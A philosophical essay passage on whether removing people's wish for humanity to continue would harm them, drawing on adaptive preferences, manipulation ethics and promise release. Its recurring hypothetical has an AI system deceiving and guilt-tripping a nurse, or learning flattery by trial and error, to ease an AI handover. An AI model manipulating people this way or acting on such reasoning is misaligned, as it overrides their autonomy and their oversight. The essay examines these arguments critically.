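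If we extend this account to reasons for helping other people, the planners have a reason to let humanity continue and no reason of this kind to change the nurse's mind. Judging the removal of her wish separately from the handover doesn't avoid this problem, because removing the wish makes the handover more likely, and that is a reason against removing it while she still has it. This holds even if, as Dorsey thinks, changing one's future desires is in itself neither prudent nor imprudent, and even though the handover would go against nothing she wants once she is indifferent.

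Dietz agrees that the athlete shouldn't take the pill. He objects that Dorsey also has to say the pill would make the athlete better off, so the athlete has a self-interested reason to refuse it even though refusing is worse for him. People who call the pill a tragedy presumably think it would make him worse off. Dietz allows that there may be other reasons to refuse, such as being true to oneself, or respecting autonomy when the desires are someone else's. But those reasons compete with welfare, and a large enough gain in satisfaction could outweigh them.

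### Preference-affecting views

St. Jules explains why the pill would be worse for Arneson by applying to preferences the rules that some philosophers apply to people. If killing a man is bad for him, creating a happy stranger doesn't make up for it. In the same way, creating a satisfied preference doesn't make up for frustrating one that someone already has. St. Jules calls such theories preference-affecting views.

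He appeals to the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they want us to treat them. If we force the pill on Arneson, we break the rule at that moment, even if he is grateful afterwards. If we don't, the grateful Arneson never exists, so we haven't neglected anybody's wishes.

Some of these views count only present preferences, and others count only preferences that will exist whatever we choose. Both kinds have the same problems as the rules Dietz considers. St. Jules prefers to judge every option by the preferences people actually have or will actually come to have, which he describes in *actualism asymmetry and extinction* as being concerned with exactly what we would actually care about.

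Dietz objects that such a rule gives absurd results about what might have happened. If someone has in fact hypnotised a woman into wanting *The Song of Roland*, the rule implies that giving her the book without the hypnosis would have benefited her just as much, even though she wouldn't have wanted it. The philosopher Eden Lin adds that, under such a rule, a person could count as well off in an imagined life where all his desires are frustrated.

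This oddity is closely tied to what makes the rule useful to the nurse. If she keeps her wish, the planners' alternative counts as bad for her under the rule because it goes against that wish, even though she wouldn't have minded it. But if the planners go ahead, her actual preferences will include years of indifference. St. Jules accepts that some views of this kind can favour whichever outcome comes about, because each is best by the preferences of the people actually in it.

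The simplest version that avoids this problem evaluates every policy by the wishes people had before the planners did anything. The middle column shows its scores for the example with 100 people who each have the wish at strength 10. The last column also subtracts the 5,000 points of frustration that later generations would have, but still gives no credit for their satisfied preferences.

| Policy | Only existing wishes count | Later people's frustrations count too |
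|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 1,000 | −4,000 |
| Handover with the wish intact | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wish removed, then handover | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wish replaced by a wish for the handover, then handover | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The results in both columns fit the common feeling that removing the wish is no better than overriding it, but they differ on whether humanity should continue. Continuing comes out better in the middle column only because that column leaves out all later people, including any who would have terrible lives. This is hard to accept because, as Dietz notes, it seems harmful to give someone a desire that will go unfulfilled. Yet if new frustrations count and new satisfactions don't, the handover again comes out better, with no need to change anyone's mind.

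A reactive theorist could restore the balance by giving later people's satisfied preferences some weight, but Dietz points out that this makes it harder to defend the original claim that creating satisfied desires is no benefit. St. Jules expects preference-affecting views to give less priority to preventing extinction, and says extinction could even be good on such views.

St. Jules also considers a hybrid, on which new satisfied preferences count for something but must be stronger to outweigh existing ones. Suppose that new preferences, whether satisfied or frustrated, count at a fifth of their strength, and existing ones count in full. Continuing then scores 4,000. For the handover to win, the planners would have to give each of the 100 people a wish for it with a strength of more than 250, compared with 160 on the symmetric view. The hybrid gives later generations some weight and makes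 it harder, though not impossible, to outweigh people's existing wish by giving them a new one. St. Jules rejects it because he thinks it still imposes too much on people. The hybrid looks like the best of these options for anyone who wants both to respect the existing wish and to count later lives.

### When changing a desire seems right

A theory can also protect existing wishes too much. It seems kind to steer Zinke's teenager, who can't sing, away from her dream of being a pop star. Yu raises similar cases against Dorsey. A man who badly wants to be taller can't change his height and would be much better off content with it. A woman who wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent would struggle for money and self-esteem, while engineering would suit her very well. On Dorsey's account, neither has a self-interested reason to change what they want. That seems wrong, especially for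 the man, because keeping his wish can't bring him closer to fulfilling it.

Zinke adds a case in which two people's preferences conflict. Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants to spend it by the sea. They can afford only one trip and are determined to go together. No change to the world will satisfy both, so a friend who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible should try to change Ann's or Ben's mind.

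People who want a handover and people who want humanity to continue can't both have their way. Suppose 70 million people in the planners' world want the handover, 700 million want humanity to continue, and all these wishes are equally strong. Converting the 70 million and letting humanity continue would satisfy 770 million wishes. So would converting the 700 million and handing over. Someone who counts only the wishes satisfied at the end has no reason to prefer either option, except that the second takes more work because ten times as many minds must be changed. A rule that puts existing wishes first clearly favours leaving the 700 million alone.

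Zinke's preference adjustment machine shows why such a rule seems necessary. She notes that the machine is no more appealing if it can't add preferences and can only change what the existing ones are for.

Zinke doubts that a preference theory can justify putting existing wishes first. Barry would answer that their priority follows from caring about what people want, not from valuing satisfaction itself. This justifies the priority, but it means giving up the theory Zinke started from and taking on the difficulties Dietz describes. In *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, Goodin (1991) similarly objects that maximising want-satisfaction treats wants as if they had moral claims of their own, when we should care about how people's lives go. But this doesn't settle whether a nurse who has happily lost her wish is living a worse life.

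Zinke's rule also has a loophole, because its exception for wishes that are impossible to fulfil applies, as worded, no matter why they became impossible. If the planners first made the handover irreversible, the wish that humanity continue would be as hopeless as the teenager's dream of being a pop star, and under the rule the planners should then help people get over it.

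## Adaptive preferences: wishes dropped because they cannot be fulfilled

Planners who made the handover irreversible might not need to help anyone give up the wish that humanity continue, because people often stop wanting what they can't have. A preference is adaptive if someone forms or drops it because their options have narrowed. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about how much weight such preferences deserve.

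### The fox who stopped wanting grapes

In a fable by Aesop that La Fontaine retold, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine, finds that he can't reach them and decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians in the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983). He asks why satisfying wants should be the test of a social choice if the process that shapes those wants has already pre-empted the choice. For a utilitarian, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so it would be circular to justify keeping them from him by saying that he doesn't want them.

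Suppose the fox wanted the grapes with a strength of 10, and only wishes he still has count.

| What happens | Antifrustrationism | Symmetric view |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the grapes | 0 | 10 |
| He goes on wanting them in vain | −10 | −10 |
| He stops wanting them | 0 | 0 |
| He comes to want, just as strongly, not to eat them | 0 | 10 |

The last row follows a suggestion in Richard Holton's preface to a later edition of Elster's book. A fox who positively wanted not to eat the grapes would have a satisfied desire and would not be mistaken about how they taste. According to Holton, Elster thinks the fox would still have done better with the grapes. Supporters of the symmetric view can agree until the fox acquires the desire not to eat them, but antifrustrationists have to disagree as soon as he loses the desire to eat them.

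Elster also complained that a theory of this kind gives no guidance about people who adapt to everything, because whatever we do will satisfy them. If the 700 million people in the planners' world could adapt like this, their wishes would count neither for nor against a handover. An antifrustrationist who adds up frustrations would then have only the frustrations of later generations to count, and these favour the handover.

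Elster thought some changes of this sort were compatible with autonomy. He used the term "character planning" for cases where someone sees that their options are limited and deliberately trains themselves to want what they can have. In the fox's case, a drive working "behind his back" adjusts his desires to what he can have, without any deliberate effort on his part.

The difference between the fox's change of heart and character planning is hard to state exactly. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts of it in Elster's book and rejects them all as they stand. The first is that the fox's change is a causal process, but so is character planning. The second is that the fox's change is unconscious, but that would make hunger and sleepiness suspect too, since hardly anyone plans those. The third is that in character planning a preference about one's preferences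 guides the change. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wishes. If she stifles the wish, a preference about her own wishes has guided the change, but it still looks like the work of her upbringing.

Colburn's test is whether the influence is covert, meaning that it can explain the preference only while the person is unaware that it does. In one example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learned about the frames, they might still want some, but they would need a reason of their own, so the frames would no longer be the whole explanation. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it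 only because they are out of reach. Someone who deliberately shapes their own character knows why their wishes are changing, so the influence isn't covert.

### People who have stopped wanting more

Adaptation came to matter in politics through cases of poverty and the treatment of women. The economist Amartya Sen pointed to beggars, landless labourers and subjugated wives who make life bearable by taking pleasure in small mercies and wanting nothing that seems out of reach. Judged by their desires, they may appear to be doing fairly well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum also met badly malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation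 until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

Critics of desire theories usually conclude that satisfying an adapted preference is not a real benefit. Antifrustrationists can agree, because they think satisfying a preference is never a benefit. Critics have to object instead that antifrustrationists see no loss when a person stops wanting anything more.

The government programme is an awkward case for antifrustrationism. Suppose it made 50 women want clean water, each with a strength of 10. Until the water arrived, their frustration would put both scores at −500. Once it arrived, the symmetric score would rise to 500, but the antifrustrationist score would only return to 0. For an antifrustrationist, then, creating the wish could at best do no harm, and it would make things worse if the water never came.

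A good reply is that the women presumably wanted their children not to fall ill, and dirty water frustrates that wish whether or not the women blame the water. They can therefore be badly off even if they don't want clean water for its own sake, and the programme can help them by getting them to demand it.

Harriet Baber defends preference theories by arguing that the deprived people in Nussbaum's examples don't really prefer the lives they have. In her view, we think they are badly off because they would choose something better if they knew about it and could get it. When people have truly come to like poor conditions, she thinks they are usually better off getting what they now like.

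Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, reaches a similar view of Vasanti. She hates the abuse but is resigned to it, because she has come to believe that nothing she does will help or that her happiness doesn't matter. Her preference is still there. Breakey suspects that something similar happens in many of Elster's cases. People who can't have something may dwell on its defects until they feel only distaste for it, but they still have the desire. If the lost lover or the promotion becomes available, they quickly admit that they wanted it all along.

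All this helps antifrustrationists, because a desire that remains is still frustrated and they can count it in full. They only have to distinguish a person who has stopped wanting something from one who still wants it but has stopped hoping or complaining.

But this defence works much less well for the wish that humanity continue. The fox is still hungry after he gives up on the grapes, and a poor woman who expects nothing better still worries about her children. A nurse who completely stops caring whether there will be people in 2500 need not have any other wish that their absence would frustrate.

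Breakey mentions a possible way to tell which wishes matter most, the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven's distinction between wants and needs. Needs don't adjust to all conditions, so they mark the limits of human adaptability. When people can't adapt, they sink into helplessness. Samuel Scheffler conjectures that people in a world without children would react much like this, losing heart in most of what they do. If he is right, the continuation of humanity may be closer to a need than to a want. If people in such a world would cheerfully take up other things, this test gives no reason to protect the wish that humanity continue.

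### Which repairs an antifrustrationist can accept

One repair is to count the wishes people would have if they were fully informed. A fully informed fox, for example, would know that the grapes are sweet. The approach still has supporters, judging by the title of *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. Zinke quotes Richard Arneson's description of a person's ideal preferences as those they would have after thorough and calm deliberation, with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning.

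The ideal fox would also know that he can't reach the grapes, and might sensibly stop wanting them for that reason. To get the intended result, the theory has to exclude facts about what is possible from what the ideal fox knows. It also has to count frustrations of preferences that nobody has, which fits badly with Fehige's assumption that a world's value depends on the preferences it contains. An antifrustrationist could still insist that satisfying an ideal preference adds nothing, but a person without a certain wish might now score −10 instead of 0 for lacking something they would want if they knew more. Having no preference would then be as good as having a satisfied one only if full information wouldn't have produced the preference, which gives up a large part of the original thesis.

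The repair might not stop the planners either. Zinke thinks her argument for sometimes changing people's preferences applies to ideal preferences too. An AI system might change the nurse so deeply that no amount of information or calm reflection would bring her wish back.

An antifrustrationist can more easily accept counting the wishes people had before they adapted. Those wishes existed, so the antifrustrationist only has to accept the whole-life view, that lost wishes still count. But many of the people Sen and Nussbaum had in mind may never have wanted more than they had, because they grew up with so little. Similarly, if the planners waited until a generation had grown up without the wish that humanity continue, that generation would have no earlier wishes to count.

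Nussbaum's own solution is an objective list of goods, including health, education and control over one's surroundings. This abandons antifrustrationism, because if these goods make a life better, a life with plenty of them can be better than no life, and preferences are not all that matters.

A more cautious antifrustrationist might add only things that are bad for people whatever they want, such as illiteracy or constant fear. That would explain what is wrong with the lives of women who have stopped asking for clean water. This view still gives up the assumption that only preferences count, but keeps 0 as the highest possible score. It gives no reason for humanity to continue, because people who never exist can't be illiterate or afraid.

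### In defence of giving up a wish

Many adapted preferences seem healthy. Nussbaum herself gives the example of adults who are better off for having lost their childhood wish to fly. In a paper that calls adaptive preferences a red herring, Dale Dorsey argues that being adaptive doesn't explain why a preference should count for less. When an adapted preference does seem suspect, there should be another explanation, which could apply equally to preferences that aren't adaptive.

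The planners' original scheme supports Dorsey. They talk people out of the wish while humanity could still easily continue, so narrowed options aren't the reason people drop it. Strictly speaking, then, the loss of the wish isn't adaptive, but it is no less troubling.

Donald Bruckner, who also defends counting desires from a person's past, proposes that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however it arose. An example from Breakey shows the appeal of this test. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, whatever we think of her parents. Similarly, a nurse who had lost her wish and was content without it might have a good complaint against anyone who tried to force it back on her. But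 her contentment wouldn't justify what the planners did, just as Amy's love of tennis doesn't justify what her parents did.

Bruckner concedes that his notion of reflection needs more work. Requiring full information would be far too demanding, but a person can reflect and still endorse something plainly irrational. If the planners had altered a person's judgement along with her wishes, she would presumably endorse the result. Zinke doubts that a pure preference theory can justify putting existing wishes first, and this doubt also applies to Bruckner's test and Elster's distinction.

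Rosa Terlazzo thinks the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad from another. An experience may change a person so much that, afterwards, what they have come to want is better for them than what they would otherwise have wanted. Yet it may have been better for the person they were before to change in some other way. On this view, we can feel that the nurse has lost something and still admit that there may be no kind way to give it back. An antifrustrationist who counts only present wishes can explain why giving it back might be unkind, but not what the nurse has lost.

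The oldest defence of giving up desires comes from the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to want things one is unlikely to get. It at first seems to support antifrustrationism. The Stoic Epictetus said, "He who fails to obtain the object of his desire is disappointed." Breakey also lists the fear of losing what one wants, the discomfort of wanting, and the conflict between hopeless desires and others as reasons to give up a desire. He argues that it is reasonable to drop a wish for such reasons, even if one hardly notices doing so, provided the wish really has little chance of being fulfilled. The fox in the fable goes further and wrongly decides that the grapes would be no good to anyone.

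But these reasons are almost all about how it feels to want something in vain, and frustration in Fehige's sense is not a feeling. If a cheerful woman wants there to be people in 2500 and wrongly assumes that there will be, her wish is frustrated, but she doesn't feel it, so Epicurus would have little reason to worry about her.

The Stoics also had a reason for giving up wishes that counts directly against the planners. Epictetus held that people who want what others can give or withhold are in those others' power, so anyone who wants to be free should want only what is up to them. Giving up a wish for this reason is a way of taking control of one's own life, and planners take that control away when they remove the wish from somebody else.

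Someone can also give up a wish without giving up the effort to fulfil it. According to Breakey, the Stoics still tried to change the world but defined success as acting well, which bad luck couldn't take from them. A Stoic could therefore spend her life trying to prevent human extinction without making her happiness depend on the result. It is hard to say whether she would still wish for humanity to continue. If working steadily for something is enough to count as wanting it, a handover would frustrate her preference even if she accepted it calmly.

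Buddhists also aim to free themselves from craving, but an epigraph in *Sour Grapes*, apparently by the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, distinguishes them from the fox. The fox's claim that the grapes are unripe would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes, when he should have seen that desire itself is an illusion. By this standard, someone who let go of their attachment to the future would be following the Buddhist path if they had come to see that attachment clearly, but not if they had persuaded themselves, like the fox, that humanity had never been worth much.

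Few people could do this at will. In his preface, Elster admits he was once too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character, and calls it hubris to think one can be master of one's soul. Some states are hard to reach by aiming at them directly. Most insomniacs make their sleeplessness worse by trying to sleep, and trying hard not to care about the end of humanity might well make people care more.

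### A geologist, a bus driver and a pharmacist

Three imaginary people once wanted humanity to continue, each with a strength of 10. A geologist learns that a passing star will make the earth uninhabitable in 150 years, and that nobody can prevent this or escape it. After some bad months, she stops wanting what can't happen. The planners repeatedly tell a bus driver in their world that the handover is inevitable. After much the same bad months, he also stops wanting humanity to continue. A pharmacist expects humanity to go on for a very long time. Over several years she reads and argues about the subject with people on both sides, and concludes that a world of flourishing AI minds would be no worse than one with people in it, so she no longer minds which of the two comes about.

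An antifrustrationist who counts only present wishes gives all three a score of 0, even if humanity ends, because none of them still has the wish.

Suppose the geologist, the driver and the pharmacist learn that the star will miss the earth and the planners have given up. The geologist and the driver would probably be overjoyed, while the pharmacist would be indifferent, because she never thought there was an obstacle. She had stopped believing that the continuation of humanity was worth wanting, whereas the other two had only stopped believing it was possible. If their wish returned at once, perhaps they had it all along and had only suppressed it. An antifrustrationist could then count it as frustrated and give each of them −10 if humanity ends. But if the driver's indifference had become complete after twenty years, the good news might not affect him, and his score would go back to 0.

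This test doesn't separate the geologist from the driver, because both reason in much the same way from what they believe. They differ in where the obstacle came from. Nobody made the star, and it would arrive whatever the geologist wanted. But the people telling the driver that the handover is inevitable are also bringing it about, and it helps them if he gives up.

The planners' claim that the handover is inevitable may even be false when they first make it. Suppose the handover would fail if 300 million people actively resisted it. While 700 million people still want humanity to continue, it is far from inevitable. But if 500 million of them believe the planners and lose interest, only 200 million are left to resist, which is too few to stop it, and the claim becomes true. Breakey expects people to endorse an adaptation on reflection when it rests on accurate information. The driver's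 information was inaccurate in the first year but had become accurate by the tenth because people like him had adapted.

He is vulnerable to this because, as Breakey observes, people adapt their wishes to what law and custom lead them to expect. Breakey takes this as a reason for governments to keep expectations stable. Few expectations are as settled as the expectation that there will be another generation. Someone who unsettles it can change what people want without giving them any reason to think another generation less worth wanting.

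The driver fails Colburn's test only if he deceives himself. If he decides that people were never up to much, and believes this only because he thinks they are finished, the real cause of his indifference has to stay hidden from him, as the fox's does. But if he says openly that the planners have won and that he would rather not spend his life minding, nothing is covert. Colburn claims only that covert influence undermines independence, and leaves open whether a person free of it can lack independence for some other reason. He also cites David Zimmerman's worry that Elster can't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone consciously gets rid of desires because their options have shrunk drastically. The driver who openly chooses to stop minding seems to be a clear case of self-abnegation.

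A whole-life antifrustrationist also counts wishes that people used to have. If humanity ends, the geologist and the driver therefore each score −10. So does the pharmacist, unless the theory makes an exception for wishes that people have rejected as mistaken, which Parfit thought reasonable. With that exception she scores 0, which seems right. Although the geologist and the driver have equal scores, nobody could have fulfilled her wish, whereas the planners could have fulfilled his by dropping their plan. They are therefore responsible for his 10 points of frustration in a way that nobody is for hers.

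Even this version ranks only outcomes. It gives the planners' announcement the same score as a preventable accident that left the driver with the same belief and the same lost wish. Most people would think worse of the announcement, because the planners used the driver's good sense about hopeless wishes to get something from him.

The geologist's and the driver's indifference is also a limited guide to what others should do. Breakey argues that adapted preferences can be good reasons for people to accept or refuse what happens to themselves, but poor reasons for deciding what opportunities others should have. The driver dropped his wish because doing so made sense for someone in his position. His daughter's position may be different, particularly if she is among those who could still stop the planners.

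## Manipulation, consent and the step from value to permission

Antifrustrationism only ranks outcomes, so the planners who told the bus driver that the handover was inevitable can't show that this was permissible just by pointing out that he scores 0 if only present wishes count. They also need a principle about how people should act on the ranking. A surgeon can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to kill a patient whose organs would save five others.

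### From the best outcome to a permitted act

The philosopher Johann Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, attributes the simplest such principle to G. E. Moore, who held that the right action is the one that would produce the most good. If the planners add up frustrations, Moore's principle requires their scheme, because in the example with 100 people, removing the wish and then handing over scored 0 and letting humanity continue scored −5,000. The nurse would act wrongly if she refused to talk to the AI system, and so would a minister who cancelled the programme. If only living people count, fulfilling the wish and removing it score the same, and Moore's principle permits either.

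Fehige's Pareto principle often leaves two options unranked, so the planners also need a rule for what they may do in such cases. If one of the 100 people keeps the wish, neither the handover nor continuing is better than the other. A permissive rule forbids only options that are worse than some alternative, so the planners may go ahead, since the handover isn't worse than continuing. A cautious rule forbids any change that isn't at least as good as leaving things alone, so they may not go ahead, since the handover isn't at least as good as continuing. The lone objector therefore has a veto only if the planners accept the cautious rule, and Fehige's ranking gives no reason to prefer that rule.

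Without some such rule, the argument for removal doesn't show that removal is permissible. Someone can consistently believe that removal would lead to the best outcome but is impermissible. Frick goes further and reverses Moore's order, holding that whether one outcome is better than another depends on what reasons we have for bringing about one rather than the other. If he is right, the planners can't first establish that a world without the wish is at least as good and then infer that they may create it. They would have to show that they have no reason against removing people's wishes before they could rank the outcomes.

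### Reasons, tricks and drugs

In 2040, the nurse could lose her wish in three ways. The AI system could give her reasons, setting out the case for AI successors along with the best objections to it, and she could come to agree. It could manipulate her by telling her falsely that her friends have all stopped caring, making her feel guilty about the world her grandchildren would inherit, and returning to the subject every evening until she gave in. Or the planners could alter her mind directly by putting a drug in her coffee that made the wish fade overnight.

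If present wishes are all that count, she scores 0 in all three cases. Under Moore's principle, the planners should then use whichever method is cheapest and most reliable, which may well be the drug.

Drugging her is manipulation in a broad sense, because it bypasses her reasoning, but she plays even less part in the change than someone who gives in to guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes everyday manipulation from the wholesale reprogramming of minds that philosophers imagine in debates about free will. Deleting one wish with a drug is like reprogramming in its method, but the change is as limited as in everyday manipulation.

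Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some say that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, as a hidden advertisement would if it made people buy a drink without thinking. This fits the drug, but the nurse is still reasoning to some extent when the AI system makes her feel guilty. A looser version covers any influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. That fits the lie about her friends, but hardly fits the nightly nagging.

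Others think manipulators trick people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. A planner who sincerely accepts antifrustrationism is a hard case for them. He tells the nurse that she would lose nothing by giving up her wish, and he means it. Claudia Mills describes manipulators as offering reasons they know to be bad, so by her account he isn't manipulating the nurse. Other philosophers ask whether the reasons are in fact bad, whatever the speaker believes, so for them the answer depends on whether antifrustrationism is true. Even if it is, he has shown the nurse only that it would be convenient not to want humanity to continue, which has no bearing on whether humanity is worth continuing.

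A third group of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. A doctor might make clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses some medicine, and the patient might take it to stay on good terms with him, without being convinced. The AI system could put similar pressure on the nurse without lying. But according to the encyclopedia's entry, it is doubtful that continuing to offer good arguments to someone who has asked you to stop is manipulation. The planners' years of patiently talking to the nurse might therefore be an intolerable way to treat her even if they don't count as manipulation.

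Manipulation can also happen without anyone planning it. An AI system instructed to change people's minds could settle on guilt and flattery by trial and error, because they work. If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, it would be hard to say who had manipulated the nurse. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem because he thinks influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons is enough to count as manipulation.

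### Whether the wrong needs a frustrated preference

Hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, since it often seems wrong even when it benefits its target. If that view were right, an antifrustrationist who counts only present wishes could dismiss the complaint about manipulation, because the nurse ends up with no frustrated wish and so has not been harmed.

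The more usual explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. If so, the AI system wrongs the nurse while it is manipulating her, ten years before the handover, and her later contentment doesn't cancel that wrong. Sarah Buss has objected that manipulated people still make their own choices. Her objection is fair for a man whom a salesman flatters into buying a car, but the nurse isn't making a choice when she loses one of the attitudes on which she would base her choices.

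Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as devices to operate. In Massimo Renzo's subtler version, the manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons and makes it serve the manipulator's own ends, even when the end is that person's happiness. This description fits the planners well, because they want the nurse's wish gone so that it no longer counts against their plan. It fits the drug less well, since the drug makes no use of her reasoning, but giving it to her is a very clear case of treating someone as a device.

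The planners would have more room to argue on some views of manipulation. Robert Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes. An antifrustrationist could agree that the nurse is mistaken about her friends but deny that her indifference to humanity's future is a mistake. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On her view, critics would have to show that the planners infringe one of the nurse's rights, perhaps a right against interference with her mind.

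The planners might also say that parents, schools and films already influence whether people want humanity to continue, and that nobody asks permission for that. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, argue similarly. The encyclopedia replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job off the train just as the doors close.

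So on most of these accounts the wrong remains even if no preference ends up frustrated. But that wrong may not be decisive. Most philosophers would let an interrogator trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a planner who believes that the handover would prevent billions of frustrations will think his own case is much the same.

### Promises, release and opiates

St. Jules's comparison between preferences and promises closely resembles an example in Frick's work on creating people, in which someone considers whether to promise to walk your dog tomorrow. If he promises, he meets a standard by walking the dog and fails it by staying at home. If he never promises, the standard doesn't apply. He has a reason to avoid breaking a promise, but no reason to make one just so that he can keep it. Fehige's scores for a preference follow the same pattern.

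Frick states the reason as a wide-scope conditional: one has reason to see to it that, if one makes a promise, one keeps it. One can comply by keeping the promise or by not making it. *Against conditional beneficence* points out that this amounts to avoiding the combination of making a promise and not keeping it. It objects that such reasons are purely negative and never give us grounds to want a good life to exist for its own sake. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise the account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

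If we replace the promise with the nurse's wish, the wide-scope reading gives the planners reason to ensure that, if she wants humanity to continue, it does. It seems they could comply by making sure that she doesn't want it.

Nobody can do the same with a promise, because once someone has made it, it will always be true that they did. Frick accounts for this by applying the standard to every outcome in which its basis *ever* exists, which also explains how we can owe it to the dead to keep our promises to them. If we extend his rule to wishes, the nurse's wish still counts after she has lost it. The comparison with promises therefore supports the whole-life view against the premise that losing a wish is as good as never having had it.

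However, a promise can also end through release. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that the person who receives a promise can annul it, and that cases where this person is dead or can't grant release are hard to settle. If removing a wish is like release, the planners may have no remaining obligation.

Release is something a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Joseph Raz's account of the power to change duties and rights through acts intended to change them. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that we value promises because they give us authority over what someone else must do, and that we often want this authority for its own sake. If I promise you a lift home, you decide whether I have to drive you, even if you are out of shape and the walk would do you good. It seems to follow that you don't release me just by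 losing interest in the lift; you have to tell me not to bother. By this standard, even the nurse who changed her mind for good reasons hasn't released anybody, although she might readily do so if asked.

If the planners drugged her, they couldn't rely on any release she gave. Page reports in *The Law Of Contracts* that a person can cancel a release they gave while so affected by opiates that they didn't know what they were doing. Trickery and pressure can also undo a release in law. The New York Appellate Digest summarises a case in which a woman signed a release three days after an accident, while still on pain medication. She alleged that the insurance adjuster had told her the money was for her inconvenience, not her injuries. The court explained that a clear and valid release bars a claim unless there was fraud, misrepresentation, duress or a mistake by both sides.

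Page also describes how someone can ratify such a release. A man who may have been under the influence of opiates agreed to release a railroad from liability in return for $240 and his hospital bills. He kept the money after recovering his senses, and that confirmed the agreement. His decision counted because the opiates had worn off. The nurse's thirty contented years after the handover wouldn't ratify what the planners did to her, because her contentment is an effect of the drug. She could ratify the removal only if the drug wore off, her old wish had a chance to return, and she then said that she didn't mind.

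Drugging someone to remove a wish is therefore not much like getting them to release you from a promise. An antifrustrationist's best answer is that a wish isn't much like a promise either. Nobody promised the nurse that humanity would continue, and wanting it gives her no authority over whether other people have children, so nobody needs her release.

The antifrustrationist could compare a wish with a need instead. Frick also gives the example of a climber on Everest who needs an oxygen mask, though owning a mask is no reason to climb Everest. The comparison preserves the claim that we have no reason to create a preference in order to satisfy it. Unlike a promise, a need can end without anyone's consent. If rescuers carry the climber down the mountain against his will, he no longer needs the mask.

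This reply has a drawback. The climber's need matters because of what will happen to him while he has it. If wishes matter in the same way, a wish about the year 2500 seems not to matter at all, as on the strict concurrent view. The fact that the climber would no longer need his mask also doesn't justify carrying him down.

### Rules, trust and doubts about the theory

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can still object to manipulation. They might support a general rule against it because people usually judge badly when they make exceptions. St. Jules lists several such indirect reasons in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. We should rarely be confident that changing someone's attitudes without their consent is good for them, ignoring consent in one case weakens our respect for it in others, and violating it damages the trust we need to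 achieve our aims. He thinks these are probably good reasons in practice.

But these reasons for caution weaken as humanity nears its end. Trust is valuable largely because people will have to deal with one another again, and after a handover there would be fewer people every year. If the planners succeeded, most of the people who might have learned to distrust them would never exist. The risk of failure is a better reason for caution, because if the public discovered the scheme halfway through, the planners might cause panic and violence without achieving the handover.

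Doubt about antifrustrationism itself also counts against going ahead. In the example with 100 people, continuing is 5,000 points worse than removal and handover for an antifrustrationist, but 16,000 points better on the symmetric view. If the two scales are comparable, which is debatable, a planner who gives the symmetric view a probability of more than about 24% should let humanity continue. A later generation could still choose a handover, but nobody could reverse a mistaken one. Waiting would mean accepting more frustration in the meantime, but it would leave people who cared enough about the question to find errors in the planners' reasoning, whereas removing the wish would leave few such people.

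None of this would make manipulation wrong in itself. A moral constraint against manipulation would, but St. Jules finds such a constraint odd. He asks what purpose it would serve if changing someone's attitudes really would be better for them. He adds that a constraint only on one's own conduct gives one no reason to stop other people from manipulating someone. By the same reasoning, it gives one no reason to mind if the drug got into the water supply by accident.

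The constraint looks less odd beside Owens's passenger, whose decision most people think the driver must respect even though the passenger would be better off walking. Antifrustrationists also have less reason than others to complain about a constraint. On their view, the nurse is no better off losing the wish than having it fulfilled, so she loses nothing if the planners obey the constraint and let humanity continue. The objection is much stronger if the handover will happen anyway, because a strict constraint would then leave her with a frustrated wish that a secret dose could have prevented. Some people will accept that result, since she could ask for the drug.

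In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), Matti Häyry tries to build respect for autonomy into a negative theory. He counts only the frustration of two basic needs, not to suffer and to run one's own life, and treats them as equally serious. Since the need to run one's own life isn't a preference, the planners couldn't remove it by first making the nurse relaxed about having her mind changed. Drugging her would still frustrate that need.

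But people in later generations would have this need too, and many of them would find it frustrated. If the planners simply added up all the frustrations, a handover that prevented those could still be the better option. Häyry avoids this result by refusing to add frustrations up. When an action would reduce some people's frustration and increase other people's, he defers the decision to a wider ethical inquiry, and he admits that this brings in a constraint from outside utilitarianism. This constraint does more than the need for autonomy to stop the planners.

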